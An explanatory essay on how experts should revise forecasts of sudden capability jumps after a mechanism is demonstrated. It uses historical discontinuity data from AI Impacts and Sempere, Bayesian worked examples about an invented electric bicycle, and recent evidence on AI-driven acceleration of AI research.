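# How experts revise the probability of a sudden capability jump once a mechanism for it has been shown

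## What counts as a jump, a mechanism and a demonstration

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, asked what he meant by that, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

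Since Fermi, forecasters in several fields have had to decide how far to move a forecast after someone shows all or part of a process that could lead to a sudden jump. In Fermi's case, Otto Hahn had just found that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. Climate scientists faced the problem when a computer model showed tall ice cliffs collapsing into the sea, and AI forecasters face it now that AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Rabi objected to Fermi calling a ten per cent danger "remote", but he did not dispute the figure. How much such a danger ought to worry people is a separate question from whether the figure is right.

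People who disagree about such forecasts may mean different things by "jump" and by "shown", so the terms come first.

### Measuring a jump in years

The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden jumps in the history of technology, provides a workable way to define and measure a jump. The group calls a jump a "discontinuity", which it defines as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extending the earlier trend. It measures the size of a jump by how many years early the progress arrived.

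In an invented example, the best electric bicycle of three years ago went 100 km on one charge, and the record had been rising by 4 km a year. A new one goes 220 km. The extra 120 km would have taken thirty years at the earlier rate but took three, so the jump is 27 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of a hundred years or more large. It adds the word "robust" if one of its researchers judged that the new record clearly departs from an established trend, because a trend with few or scattered points is a poor guide to what comes next.

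Because elapsed time is subtracted, the size of the jump would be zero if the 220 km bicycle had arrived thirty years after the last record, however much it surprised sellers. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explicitly excludes progress that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once.

The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve one draws through the earlier records. If the range had been growing by 4 per cent a year instead of 4 km, the same bicycle would be only 17 years early. AI Impacts leaves the choice of curve to its researchers' judgment, with straight lines and exponentials as the default, and that choice can make a jump almost disappear. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date.

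AI capability has no natural unit like the kilometre, so a claim of a jump is always a claim about a stated measure. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this criticism of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many AI tests. Modelling assumptions fix the intervals on the index, much as they do for IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as the step from 85 to 100. Measuring a jump in years of progress at the old trend doesn't avoid the problem, because the trend must first be extended on some scale.

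The first example of anything counts as infinitely many years of progress by the arithmetic above. This happened, for instance, when the number of electric bicycles went from zero to one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) sets such cases aside. It does so on the grounds that an important invention should also show up on some broader measure that already has a history. For the atomic bomb, that measure is the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

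### Jumps, slopes, effects and surprises

Now suppose that no exceptional bicycle appears, but from this year the range grows by 12 km a year instead of 4. Each annual record adds three years' progress at the old rate, so it arrives two years early, far short of the ten-year mark. But after a decade, the bicycles are twenty years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts handles this change of slope by starting a new trend at the third point, after two consecutive gains at the faster rate.

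A jump and a change of slope can happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. For three of the measures, the best description was two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older models. The fourth measure, a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

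Epoch AI puts progress on its index at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 points a year for the leading models since September 2024. At the non-reasoning rate, a jump of ten years, which is AI Impacts' standard, would take more than 60 points in one release. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows a total rise of about 17 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By that standard, reasoning models brought faster progress that began with a small step. It is a harsh standard for an index whose data begin in 2022. A forecaster may well care about a two-year jump, and should then state that threshold.

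The newest evidence also concerns slope. METR, which tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its central estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is about two years of progress in one, which puts the company one year ahead of its old trend. With so few data points, even the shape of the trend is open to argument. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the public models alone would fit a single step up at the model Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but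 argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

An intelligence explosion would be the extreme case of a changing slope. AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the same work faster, and the acceleration sustains itself. AI Impacts accepts that this "would not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but thinks that a fast enough acceleration would look much like one to the people living through it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen in months. That would appear as a sudden jump in yearly measurements but as a steepening curve in weekly ones.

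Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this sort, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. The threshold measures the rate of progress, so a company could meet it without a jump.

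Capability is separate from its effects on the world. Few people ride 200 km in a day, so the invented bicycle might change almost nothing. If a city opened its fast roads to ordinary electric bicycles, their use might double in a month with no increase in range. Some AI forecasters define their terms by effects, using *takeoff* for the period in which advanced AI transforms the world. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A takeoff is fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. By this definition, even if a laboratory built a vastly better system tomorrow, no takeoff would have happened until economic growth sped up.

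Finally, a surprise may reflect only what the forecasters did not know. If the bicycle maker had privately built machines that went 130, 160 and 190 km, its engineers would have seen a fast but continuous climb where buyers saw a leap. People who forecast AI from public releases are in the same position as the buyers. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. A jump that everybody expected still counts as a jump, because the definition compares the new record with the old trend, not with people's expectations.

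### Mechanisms, and five stages of showing that they work

A mechanism is a process that would produce the jump if it ran at full strength and nothing stopped it. For the bicycle, it might be a new electrode material that holds more charge. For AI, the most discussed candidate is automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

Both conditions in the definition are demanding, and a real process can meet neither. AI Impacts raises this objection to the intelligence explosion, arguing that self-reinforcing feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate anything. A forecaster therefore wants to know whether the mechanism exists, how strong it is and what obstructs it.

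A demonstration is evidence that the mechanism works. It comes at one of five stages, and each stage settles a different question.

| Stage | The electric bicycle | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | A chemist calculates that the new electrode could hold twice the charge | Does known science allow it, and how large could the effect be? |
| In a simulation | A computer model of the battery runs through a thousand charges | Do the parts work together, if the model's assumptions hold? |
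| In the laboratory | A battery the size of a button holds the charge on a bench | Does the real material do it at all, under favourable conditions? |
| At full size | A complete battery carries a bicycle 220 km round a test track | Does the effect survive enlargement, with the extra heat and losses? |
| In use | Commuters ride such bicycles through a winter | Does it still happen when nobody controls the conditions, at a price people will pay? |

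Success at one stage leaves the later questions open. A button-sized battery sheds heat easily, so it is poor evidence about whether a pack of several hundred will overheat. Failure at a later stage doesn't necessarily invalidate an earlier success. If the full pack catches fire, the chemist's calculation may still be right. When Fermi gave his ten per cent estimate, Hahn's laboratory result had established that uranium splits, but nobody had yet seen the splitting release new neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

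Some mechanisms can't be demonstrated at every stage. Glaciologists can't build a full-size ice sheet to break it, so they have to go straight from models to whatever they happen to observe in nature.

With AI, it is hard to separate demonstrations in the laboratory from demonstrations in use. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, is a laboratory demonstration. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, in which the length of task the systems could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. METR's study of Anthropic belongs partly to each stage, because the staff use AI in actual research but the headline speed-up comes from benchmark scores. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified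 tasks".

A speed-up may also have a cause other than the mechanism people credit. METR, in conclusions reproduced by thezvi, attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty. In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist is not persuaded, arguing that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in their rate of improvement in 2024, when nobody proposed AI assistance as the explanation. Anthropic's doubling might be the same gain from reasoning models, arriving later. If so, the scores are sound, but the demonstration of automated AI research is much weaker than it looks.

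### Words for moving a forecast

The starting probability (statisticians say "prior") is a forecaster's probability before the demonstration, and the revised probability ("posterior") is the forecaster's probability afterwards. Forecasters often start from the base rate, which is how often the event has happened among comparable past cases.

How far a forecast should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that shops will sell an electric bicycle with a 200 km range within five years, and the button-sized battery has just passed a bench test. Perhaps 90% of the designs that reach the shops pass such a test, but so do 60% of those that never do. The result is then 1.5 times as probable if the claim is true, so the forecast should move only a little. It should move much more when a full-size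 battery completes the test track, if only 5% of failed designs ever get that far. Forecasters who agree on the ratio can still reach different probabilities if they started from different ones.

Fermi's ten per cent was a revised probability, but Szilard's account gives no figure from before Hahn's discovery, so one cannot tell from it how much Fermi had changed his estimate. A matched panel provides the earlier figure by asking the same people the same question at two dates, so a shift in the average cannot come from a change in who answered. In a conditional forecast, the forecaster states in advance the probability she will hold if a specified event happens, such as forty per cent if an independent laboratory gets 200 km out of a full-size battery by June. In June one can compare her actual probability with the one she stated.

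### Experts and superforecasters

An expert here is someone with working knowledge of the mechanism or the measure, such as a nuclear physicist for uranium, a glaciologist for ice cliffs, or, for automated AI research, a researcher who builds or tests AI systems. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Some versions give more weight to experts who did well on test questions whose answers the organisers already knew.

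A superforecaster is a person with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments across many subjects. She may know nothing about electrodes, but her past probabilities have been checked against events, which is not true of most experts. An expert is better placed to notice that a chain reaction needs neutrons no one has yet observed, while a superforecaster may be quicker to ask how many promising bench tests failed. Her record is also limited, because a tournament can score only questions that resolve while it is being tracked, and questions about rare jumps seldom do.

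Experts also differ in what they have been able to read. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The report's writers can use that evidence when they revise their forecasts, but readers of the public version have to rely on what remains and on the writers' word. Cotra is one of those readers, because she works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. If the writers' forecasts differ from the readers', part of the gap may come from the evidence they saw rather than from their judgment.

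## Setting the starting probability from past jumps

Before anyone has shown a mechanism, a forecaster can start from how often jumps have happened in other technologies. The largest collection of cases, by AI Impacts, found a jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, and one of a hundred years or more in 15. Those fractions are much too high to use as a base rate, because the researchers were looking for cases of jumps.

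### How AI Impacts found and sized its jumps

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a cash bounty and searched for images of graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers then needed a measure with past data for each technology. A new cotton gin, which takes the seeds out of cotton, might raise the amount one worker cleans in a day or lower the cost of clean cotton. They chose measures largely by which figures they could find. They finished 21 case studies, which cover the 38 trends, and left around fifty suggestions unexamined or incomplete.

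For each new record, the researchers estimated the rate of progress someone at the time would have expected. They used the average rate between the previous record and an earlier one, and chose a later starting point if the trend had clearly changed.

Superconductors, which lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, make a good worked example. The first, mercury, worked below 4.2 K (kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero) in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 K. That is a rise of 30.8 K in 75 years, or 0.41 K a year, which is the rate in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 K, a gain of 58 K in one year:

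- 58 K ÷ 0.41 K a year ≈ 141 years of progress
- 141 years − 1 year elapsed = a jump of 140 years

The record then kept rising at 5.7 K a year. By that standard, the ceramic would have been only nine years early, but nobody in 1987 knew the later rate.

Such changes of pace are common. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this is a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect further fast progress.

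AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of which were large, meaning at least a hundred years. Only 20 of the 88 counted as robust, because the trends behind the rest were too patchy. Of those 20, 14 were also large, and they occurred in 12 trends, or 32 per cent of the trends studied. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, since one event can raise several measures at once.

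### What people knew before the ten clearest jumps

Grace doesn't sort the ten events by whether a mechanism was publicly known, but her accounts contain enough detail for a rough sorting.

| Event and measure | Jump in years | Was the mechanism known? | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC: height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unclear | Probably scale |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858: size of ships | About 400 | Yes, steamships were in service | Scale: it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship |
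| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858: speed of a short message | 2,085 | Yes, telegraphs worked on land | Repeated attempts to cross an ocean |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866: same measure | 1,335 | Yes, the first cable had worked for about a month | Money, after years of lost confidence |
| Paris Gun, 1918: altitude | 227 | Yes, artillery | Demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919: speed of crossing | 351 for a military load | Yes, aeroplanes had flown since 1903 | Enough range to cross |
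| George Washington Bridge, 1931: length of span | Over 100 | Yes, though the theory behind its thin deck was unconfirmed | Unclear; perhaps the new theory and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945: energy per weight | About 7,000 | Yes, from about 1939 | New physics and about $23 billion in 2018 money |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957: speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 | Yes, rockets had been improving for years | Enough range to cross |
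| The 93 K superconductor, 1987: temperature | 140 | In part: a related ceramic had reached 35 K a year earlier | A new class of material |

In at least nine of the ten cases, people could see the mechanism, or a close relative of it, before the jump. Most of these mechanisms were old, and only the bomb and the superconductor depended on a recent discovery in basic science. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, concludes that many jumps in the size of ships and buildings happened mainly because someone had the means and the desire to build something big; the methods and materials already existed. A forecaster who watches only for new mechanisms would miss such jumps, and should also watch for somebody about to spend far more than anyone has before.

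The atomic bomb combined a new mechanism with exceptional spending, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* says it would be odd for a huge natural leap in explosive power and a huge rise in spending to coincide by chance. It suggests that the physics may have prompted the spending, because the government could see a very large gain ahead and had little reason to spend small sums on the way. If so, spending is one of the ways a demonstration leads to a jump, rather than a rival explanation for it.

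The flight and missile jumps came about differently. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range, and their speed kept improving before they could make the crossing. The first to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so steady progress in aeroplanes appeared as a jump in the speed of ocean crossings.

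The missile's jump could even have been calculated in advance. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a launch speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft were, so an observer could have forecast a large jump when a rocket first had the range to cross.

Even when the mechanisms were visible, experts often disagreed about whether they would work. Korzekwa reports that the engineers of the first transatlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and that this dispute eventually led to the cable's failure. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the first atomic bomb to fail completely. Disagreement among experts is therefore weak evidence against a jump, since it preceded several that did happen.

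### A list that nobody chose for its jumps

AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. It chose technologies and measures that seemed likely to contain a jump, which pushes the figures up. The bound is loose partly because other errors push them down. The researchers studied some trends for only part of their history, and the test for robustness excludes real jumps in badly documented trends.

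The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. He reasoned that its editors had not been thinking about jumps when they compiled it. The list includes candles, condoms and roller coasters as well as radar and nuclear weapons. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the actual or possible jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

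Sempere's standard for "big" was looser than AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust jump. He supposed that about a third of his 12 would survive a more thorough investigation, in line with AI Impacts' 32 per cent. That leaves 4 of 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded up to 10 per cent.

A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied that even this might be too high, because the two studies cover successive steps. Sempere estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, and AI Impacts measured how many strong candidates had actually had a large and robust one. Of the eight technologies that both had examined, seven were on Sempere's list of big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of the seven, which is more than a third. But some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, are broad fields containing many technologies. A broad field will probably contain a jump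 somewhere, even if a typical technology within it never jumps. The researcher thought AI might be best treated as a broad field too, in which case three in seven would be about right.

Sempere correctly answered that eight cases are too few to distinguish a third from three-sevenths. He also split his 50 entries into broad and narrow ones and found a big jump in 24 per cent of each group. The breadth of the field makes no difference by that test, though the test relies on his own judgment of both breadth and jumps.

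His judgments are the weak point of the estimate, because he usually did not choose a measure before deciding whether there had been a jump. For instance, he counted the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. Another reader objected that the number of computations a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate when the MOSFET arrived in 1959. Both can be right, since he was talking about miniaturisation and the reader was talking about cost.

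Even with that weakness, 8 to 10 per cent is a better starting point than 32 per cent for the probability that a technology will ever have a large and robust jump. But forecasters usually want to know about the next ten years.

### From a count to a probability per year

The yearly rate is the number of jumps divided by the number of years in which a jump could have happened. The record for superconducting temperature had one large, robust jump between 1911 and 1993, so its rate is a little over 1 per cent a year. A trend without such a jump has a rate of zero. AI Impacts calculated the rate for each trend where the comparison made sense, and the average was 0.1 per cent a year.

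If the yearly rate is *r*, the chance of at least one jump in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. At a yearly rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance over ten years is about 1 per cent.

The estimated yearly chance of a jump depends greatly on how one averages across trends. Suppose one trend covers 100 years and has one jump, and another covers 4,900 years and has none. Averaging their yearly rates, 1 per cent and zero, gives 0.5 per cent. Pooling the years gives one jump in 5,000 years, or 0.02 per cent. AI Impacts also gets about 0.02 per cent when it pools its own data, but it cautions that thousands of early years with poor records weigh heavily on that number.

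Sempere's estimate also depended on which technologies he included and when he began counting. In his list, the average wait from the first mention of a technology to its first big jump was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of roughly 0.1 per cent a year. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the birth of the technology if that was later, the average fell to 88 years, or about 1 per cent a year.

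| Way of counting | Rate per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| AI Impacts, average of the trends | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sempere, since 1750, only technologies that did jump | about 1% | about 10% |
| Sempere, the same rate times a 10% chance that the technology ever jumps | about 0.1% | about 1% |

For a modern technology, 1 per cent in ten years is the most defensible of these starting probabilities for a large, robust jump on a given measure. The pooled rate gives too much weight to the ancient world, and the 10 per cent figure assumes that a jump will happen sooner or later. Sempere's last figure agrees with that of AI Impacts, but the two are not independent, because he took the share of one third from AI Impacts. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30 per cent chance of ever having such a jump and, if so, a 2 per cent chance each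 year. He said he had not made this adjustment in a principled way.

The rate of jumps can also be calculated per record instead of per year, but a rate from trends with years between records doesn't carry over to a field that sets them monthly. A record set a month after the last one usually adds only about a month's progress. AI Impacts found that 1.4 per cent of new records were large, robust jumps. Applying that rate to a field with twelve records a year would give about a 16 per cent chance of a jump each year, more than a hundred times the rate above.

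Another of its figures helps estimate whether a technology that reaches a given level will get there in a jump. On average, large, robust jumps made up 14 per cent of all the progress in a trend. Jumps can be rare and still account for a good share of the progress, because each covers so much ground. The superconductor jump of 1987 took one year out of the 82 between 1911 and 1993, but it supplied almost half of the total rise in temperature and passed 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. A reasonable starting probability is therefore 1 per cent for a jump within ten years, and something nearer 14 per cent for a given level being reached in a jump, if it is reached at all. Both figures are biased because the sample was chosen for its jumps.

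### The choice of measure

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the atomic bomb about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, and more than 3,000 years ahead under other plausible trends. The bomb was not clearly an advance in cost. Making one more early bomb cost around $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, in 2014 money, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. Including the whole Manhattan Project raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the conventional price covers only the explosive, not the rest of the weapon. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds the wartime costs comparable, but estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing would have been about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths.

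The same split appears in the other trends. AI Impacts separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from performance measures close to its purpose, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. Of 16 product features, 13 had at least one jump of ten years or more. Only two of the six performance measures did, and neither had a large one. Grace adds that the three measures of overall value, which take cost into account, had none.

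AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, find many small ones, and so leave less room for a large one. In a separate assessment, AI Impacts judges that jumps of more than ten years are rare on "natural and desirable metrics". The evidence is thin, because it covers only nine measures and overall value is hard to track well enough to spot a jump. Still, it supports a lower starting probability for a measure that many people are trying to improve, and a higher one for a side feature that someone could push to an extreme, as the makers of the Paris Gun did with range.

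### Demonstrations that led to no jump

None of these rates depends on whether anyone has demonstrated a mechanism. The forecaster needs to know how often a known mechanism leads to a jump. Nearly all of the ten events had a visible mechanism beforehand, but that shows only how often a jump had a known mechanism. The list would look the same whether people had demonstrated 18 comparable mechanisms or 900. If nine of 18 led to jumps, a demonstration would be a very strong sign, but if nine of 900 did, it would mean a jump one time in a hundred.

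Neither AI Impacts nor Sempere counted the demonstrated mechanisms that produced no jump, and nobody else appears to have done so. AI Impacts did examine a few. Penicillin worked, but deaths from syphilis in the United States show no ten-year jump, and their steepest fall came slightly before the drug was widely used. AlexNet, a neural network that labelled images unusually well in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. AI Impacts included these cases because somebody suspected a jump, so they don't represent demonstrations in general. The collection also leaves out mechanisms that worked in the lab but never reached a product, because they set no records to graph.

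Grace comes closest to a count in an aside. After glancing at a list of advances in basic science, she estimates that about 70 in the twentieth century were on the level of nuclear fission and the new superconductors. Those two led to large, robust jumps, so the share would be about 3 per cent. The true share may well be higher, because many of the 70 brought better understanding, of pulsars for example, but no new capability, and because nobody has checked most of them for jumps. The list also covers only famous discoveries. It omits laboratory results that looked just as promising for a year or two and then faded, and a forecaster who has just read about a new demonstration can't yet tell which kind it is.

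## Working out how far a demonstration should move the forecast

Nobody has counted how often demonstrated mechanisms lead to jumps, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance for each case. It helps to separate the chance that the mechanism works from the chance that a jump follows if it does. A demonstration mainly raises the first, so a jump can remain far from certain even after a perfect demonstration.

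### The forecast in two parts

Let J stand for a jump on a stated measure by a set date, and M for the claim that the mechanism works. P(J) is the probability of J, and P(J|M) is the probability of J if M is true. A jump can come about through the mechanism or without it, so the forecast is a sum:

P(J) = P(M) × P(J|M) + P(not M) × P(J|not M)

Suppose a forecaster gives a newly proposed mechanism a 10 per cent chance of working. If it works, she thinks a large jump within ten years is as likely as not. If it doesn't, she falls back on the previous section's starting probability of 1 per cent. Her forecast is then:

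- 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.059, or 5.9 per cent

If somebody proves beyond doubt that the mechanism works, P(M) becomes 1 and her forecast rises to 50 per cent. Now take a colleague who agrees with her on everything except that he already gave the mechanism an 80 per cent chance:

- 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.402, or 40.2 per cent

The same proof moves him only from 40.2 to 50 per cent, because he already thought the mechanism would probably work. A demonstration should move a forecaster little if she expected it, however impressive it is. The size of a revision therefore doesn't show whether an expert is stubborn or open-minded, unless one knows how likely she thought the mechanism was beforehand.

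Proof of M can multiply a forecast by at most 1/P(M), which is 10 for the first forecaster and 1.25 for the second. This limit also provides a check on the starting probability. Someone who gives the jump a 1 per cent chance overall, and the mechanism a 10 per cent chance of working, can't consistently give the jump a 50 per cent chance if the mechanism works. The last two numbers imply a forecast of at least 5 per cent, so one of the three has to change.

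Forecasters who accept the same proof can also end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic shares the first forecaster's 10 per cent for M but takes P(J|M) from Grace's rough count, in which about 3 per cent of the twentieth century's great scientific advances led to a large, robust jump. The proof raises his forecast from 1.2 to 3 per cent and hers from 5.9 to 50. The gap between them grows from less than 5 points to 47, though neither has miscalculated. They always disagreed about what a working mechanism would lead to, but this barely affected their forecasts while both thought the mechanism improbable. Fermi's ten per cent was likewise the probability that a chain reaction was possible, and forecasting a bomb by a given year required a second figure, the probability of a bomb by then if it was.

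### When the demonstration may be wrong

Few demonstrations amount to proof. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of the mechanisms that work and for 20 per cent of those that don't, perhaps because of contamination or a badly calibrated instrument. Of 1,000 mechanisms like the first forecaster's, 100 work and 90 of those pass. Another 900 don't work, and 180 of those pass anyway. Only 90 of the 270 passes are genuine, so a positive result raises P(M) from 0.10 to 0.33. The forecast becomes:

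- 0.33 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.01 ≈ 0.17, or about 17 per cent

The revised forecast is nearly three times the starting figure and about a third of what proof that the mechanism works would justify. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, for the mechanism but only about 3.3 for the jump, because a working mechanism doesn't always lead to a jump and some jumps happen without it.

The false positive rate matters much more here than the false negative rate. If the test detected every working mechanism instead of 90 per cent of them, a positive result would raise the forecast to 18 per cent instead of 17. If it wrongly passed only 1 per cent of the mechanisms that don't work, instead of 20 per cent, the forecast would rise to 46 per cent. A forecaster with an hour to assess a new claim should probably use most of it to work out how the result could have appeared without the mechanism.

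Replication helps for the same reason. A second positive result with the same error rates would raise P(M) to 69 per cent and the forecast to 35 per cent, provided that the two tests' errors are independent. If both laboratories bought their samples from the same contaminated batch, the second result adds much less.

This arithmetic is worth doing before reacting to the news, because people tend to revise their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets.

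### From a working mechanism to a jump

We have not yet justified the figure of 0.5 for P(J|M). One way to estimate it is to list what else must go right. Let J be the claim that shops will sell an electric bicycle with a 200 km range within five years, and M the claim that the new electrode material holds twice the charge. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

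| Condition, given that the material works | For the bicycle | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | The extra charge is enough for 200 km, after allowing for weight | 0.90 | A laboratory measurement, then a full-size test |
| Scale | The effect survives in a complete battery | 0.80 | A full-size test |
| Resources | Someone pays to develop and manufacture it | 0.90 | A funded factory |
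| Nothing that counteracts it | The battery doesn't catch fire or wear out in a month | 0.85 | Months of ordinary use |
| Time | All this happens within five years | 0.90 | Only the calendar |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.50. Every condition is likely, yet the bicycle has only an even chance.

A calculation on paper can raise P(M) and put an upper limit on strength. A simulation can do a little more, but if its programmers assumed that heat escapes from a large battery as easily as from a small one, its results are not evidence about scale. The bench test of a button-sized battery may make M nearly certain and still leave the forecast near 50 per cent. A full-size battery that carries a bicycle 200 km round a track settles strength and scale as well, which brings the forecast to 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 69 per cent. If commuters then ride such bicycles through a winter without trouble,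 the forecast reaches about 81 per cent. The remaining uncertainty is whether a manufacturer will pay for production, and how soon.

This method can make almost any event look improbable if a forecaster splits it into enough conditions. Ten conditions at 90 per cent each, for example, multiply to 35 per cent. Forecasters can reduce this bias by judging each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones have been met, since investors are much easier to find once a full-size battery works. They can also ask whether the jump could still happen if a condition failed. A maker who can't find investors might sell the design to a larger firm, and the estimate should include that possibility.

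A demonstration can also change the later conditions. AI Impacts suggested that the physics of fission may have prompted the spending on the atomic bomb, and a convincing battery test could likewise attract money that an untested idea would not. It could also provoke opposition, such as a safety rule that delays sales. The forecaster should then use the probability of a jump given that the mechanism works *and people have seen it work*, which may be higher or lower than P(J|M).

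### Why revisions must average out in advance

Before a test, a forecaster can work out what her probability will be after each possible result. The next table shows these probabilities for the two forecasters above, using the test that passes 90 per cent of working mechanisms and 20 per cent of the others.

| | Mechanism thought doubtful | Mechanism thought probable |
|---|---|---|
| P(M) before the test | 10% | 80% |
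| Chance of a positive result | 27% | 76% |
| Forecast before the test | 5.9% | 40.2% |
| Forecast after a positive result | 17.3% | 47.4% |
| Forecast after a negative result | 1.7% | 17.3% |

If one weights the two later forecasts by the chances of the two results, their average equals the forecast before the test. For the doubtful mechanism, 0.27 × 17.3 + 0.73 × 1.7 comes to 5.9. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this as a general law. A probability splits into the part that goes with each result:

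P(J) = P(J|positive) × P(positive) + P(J|negative) × P(negative)

The left-hand side is today's forecast, and the right-hand side is the average of the later forecasts. A shorter LessWrong entry, also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out that statisticians know this rule as the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations.

The forecaster who thought the mechanism probable raises his forecast by 7 points if the test succeeds and lowers it by 23 if it fails. Success has to bring the smaller revision because it is the more likely result. Anyone who says a demonstration will probably succeed should therefore be ready to revise his forecast more sharply if it fails.

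Someone who knows nothing about batteries or AI can use the law to test whether a forecaster's probabilities are coherent. The test uses her current probability, the chance she gives a positive result, and the probability she would hold after each result. Suppose she answers 5.9 per cent, 27 per cent and, after a success, 17.3 per cent, but says a failure would not change her forecast because the research is at an early stage. The average of her later forecasts, weighted by the chance of each result, is then 9 per cent. Either her forecast should already be 9 per cent, or a failure should lower it. Similarly, someone who expects to be much more worried in a year whatever happens has reason to be more worried now.

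The absence of an expected announcement is also evidence. If the battery's makers would surely announce a success by June, hearing nothing by July should lower the forecast, and the forecaster should have allowed for that in advance. People who revise only when a demonstration makes the news will raise their forecasts over the years without having learned anything that justifies the increase.

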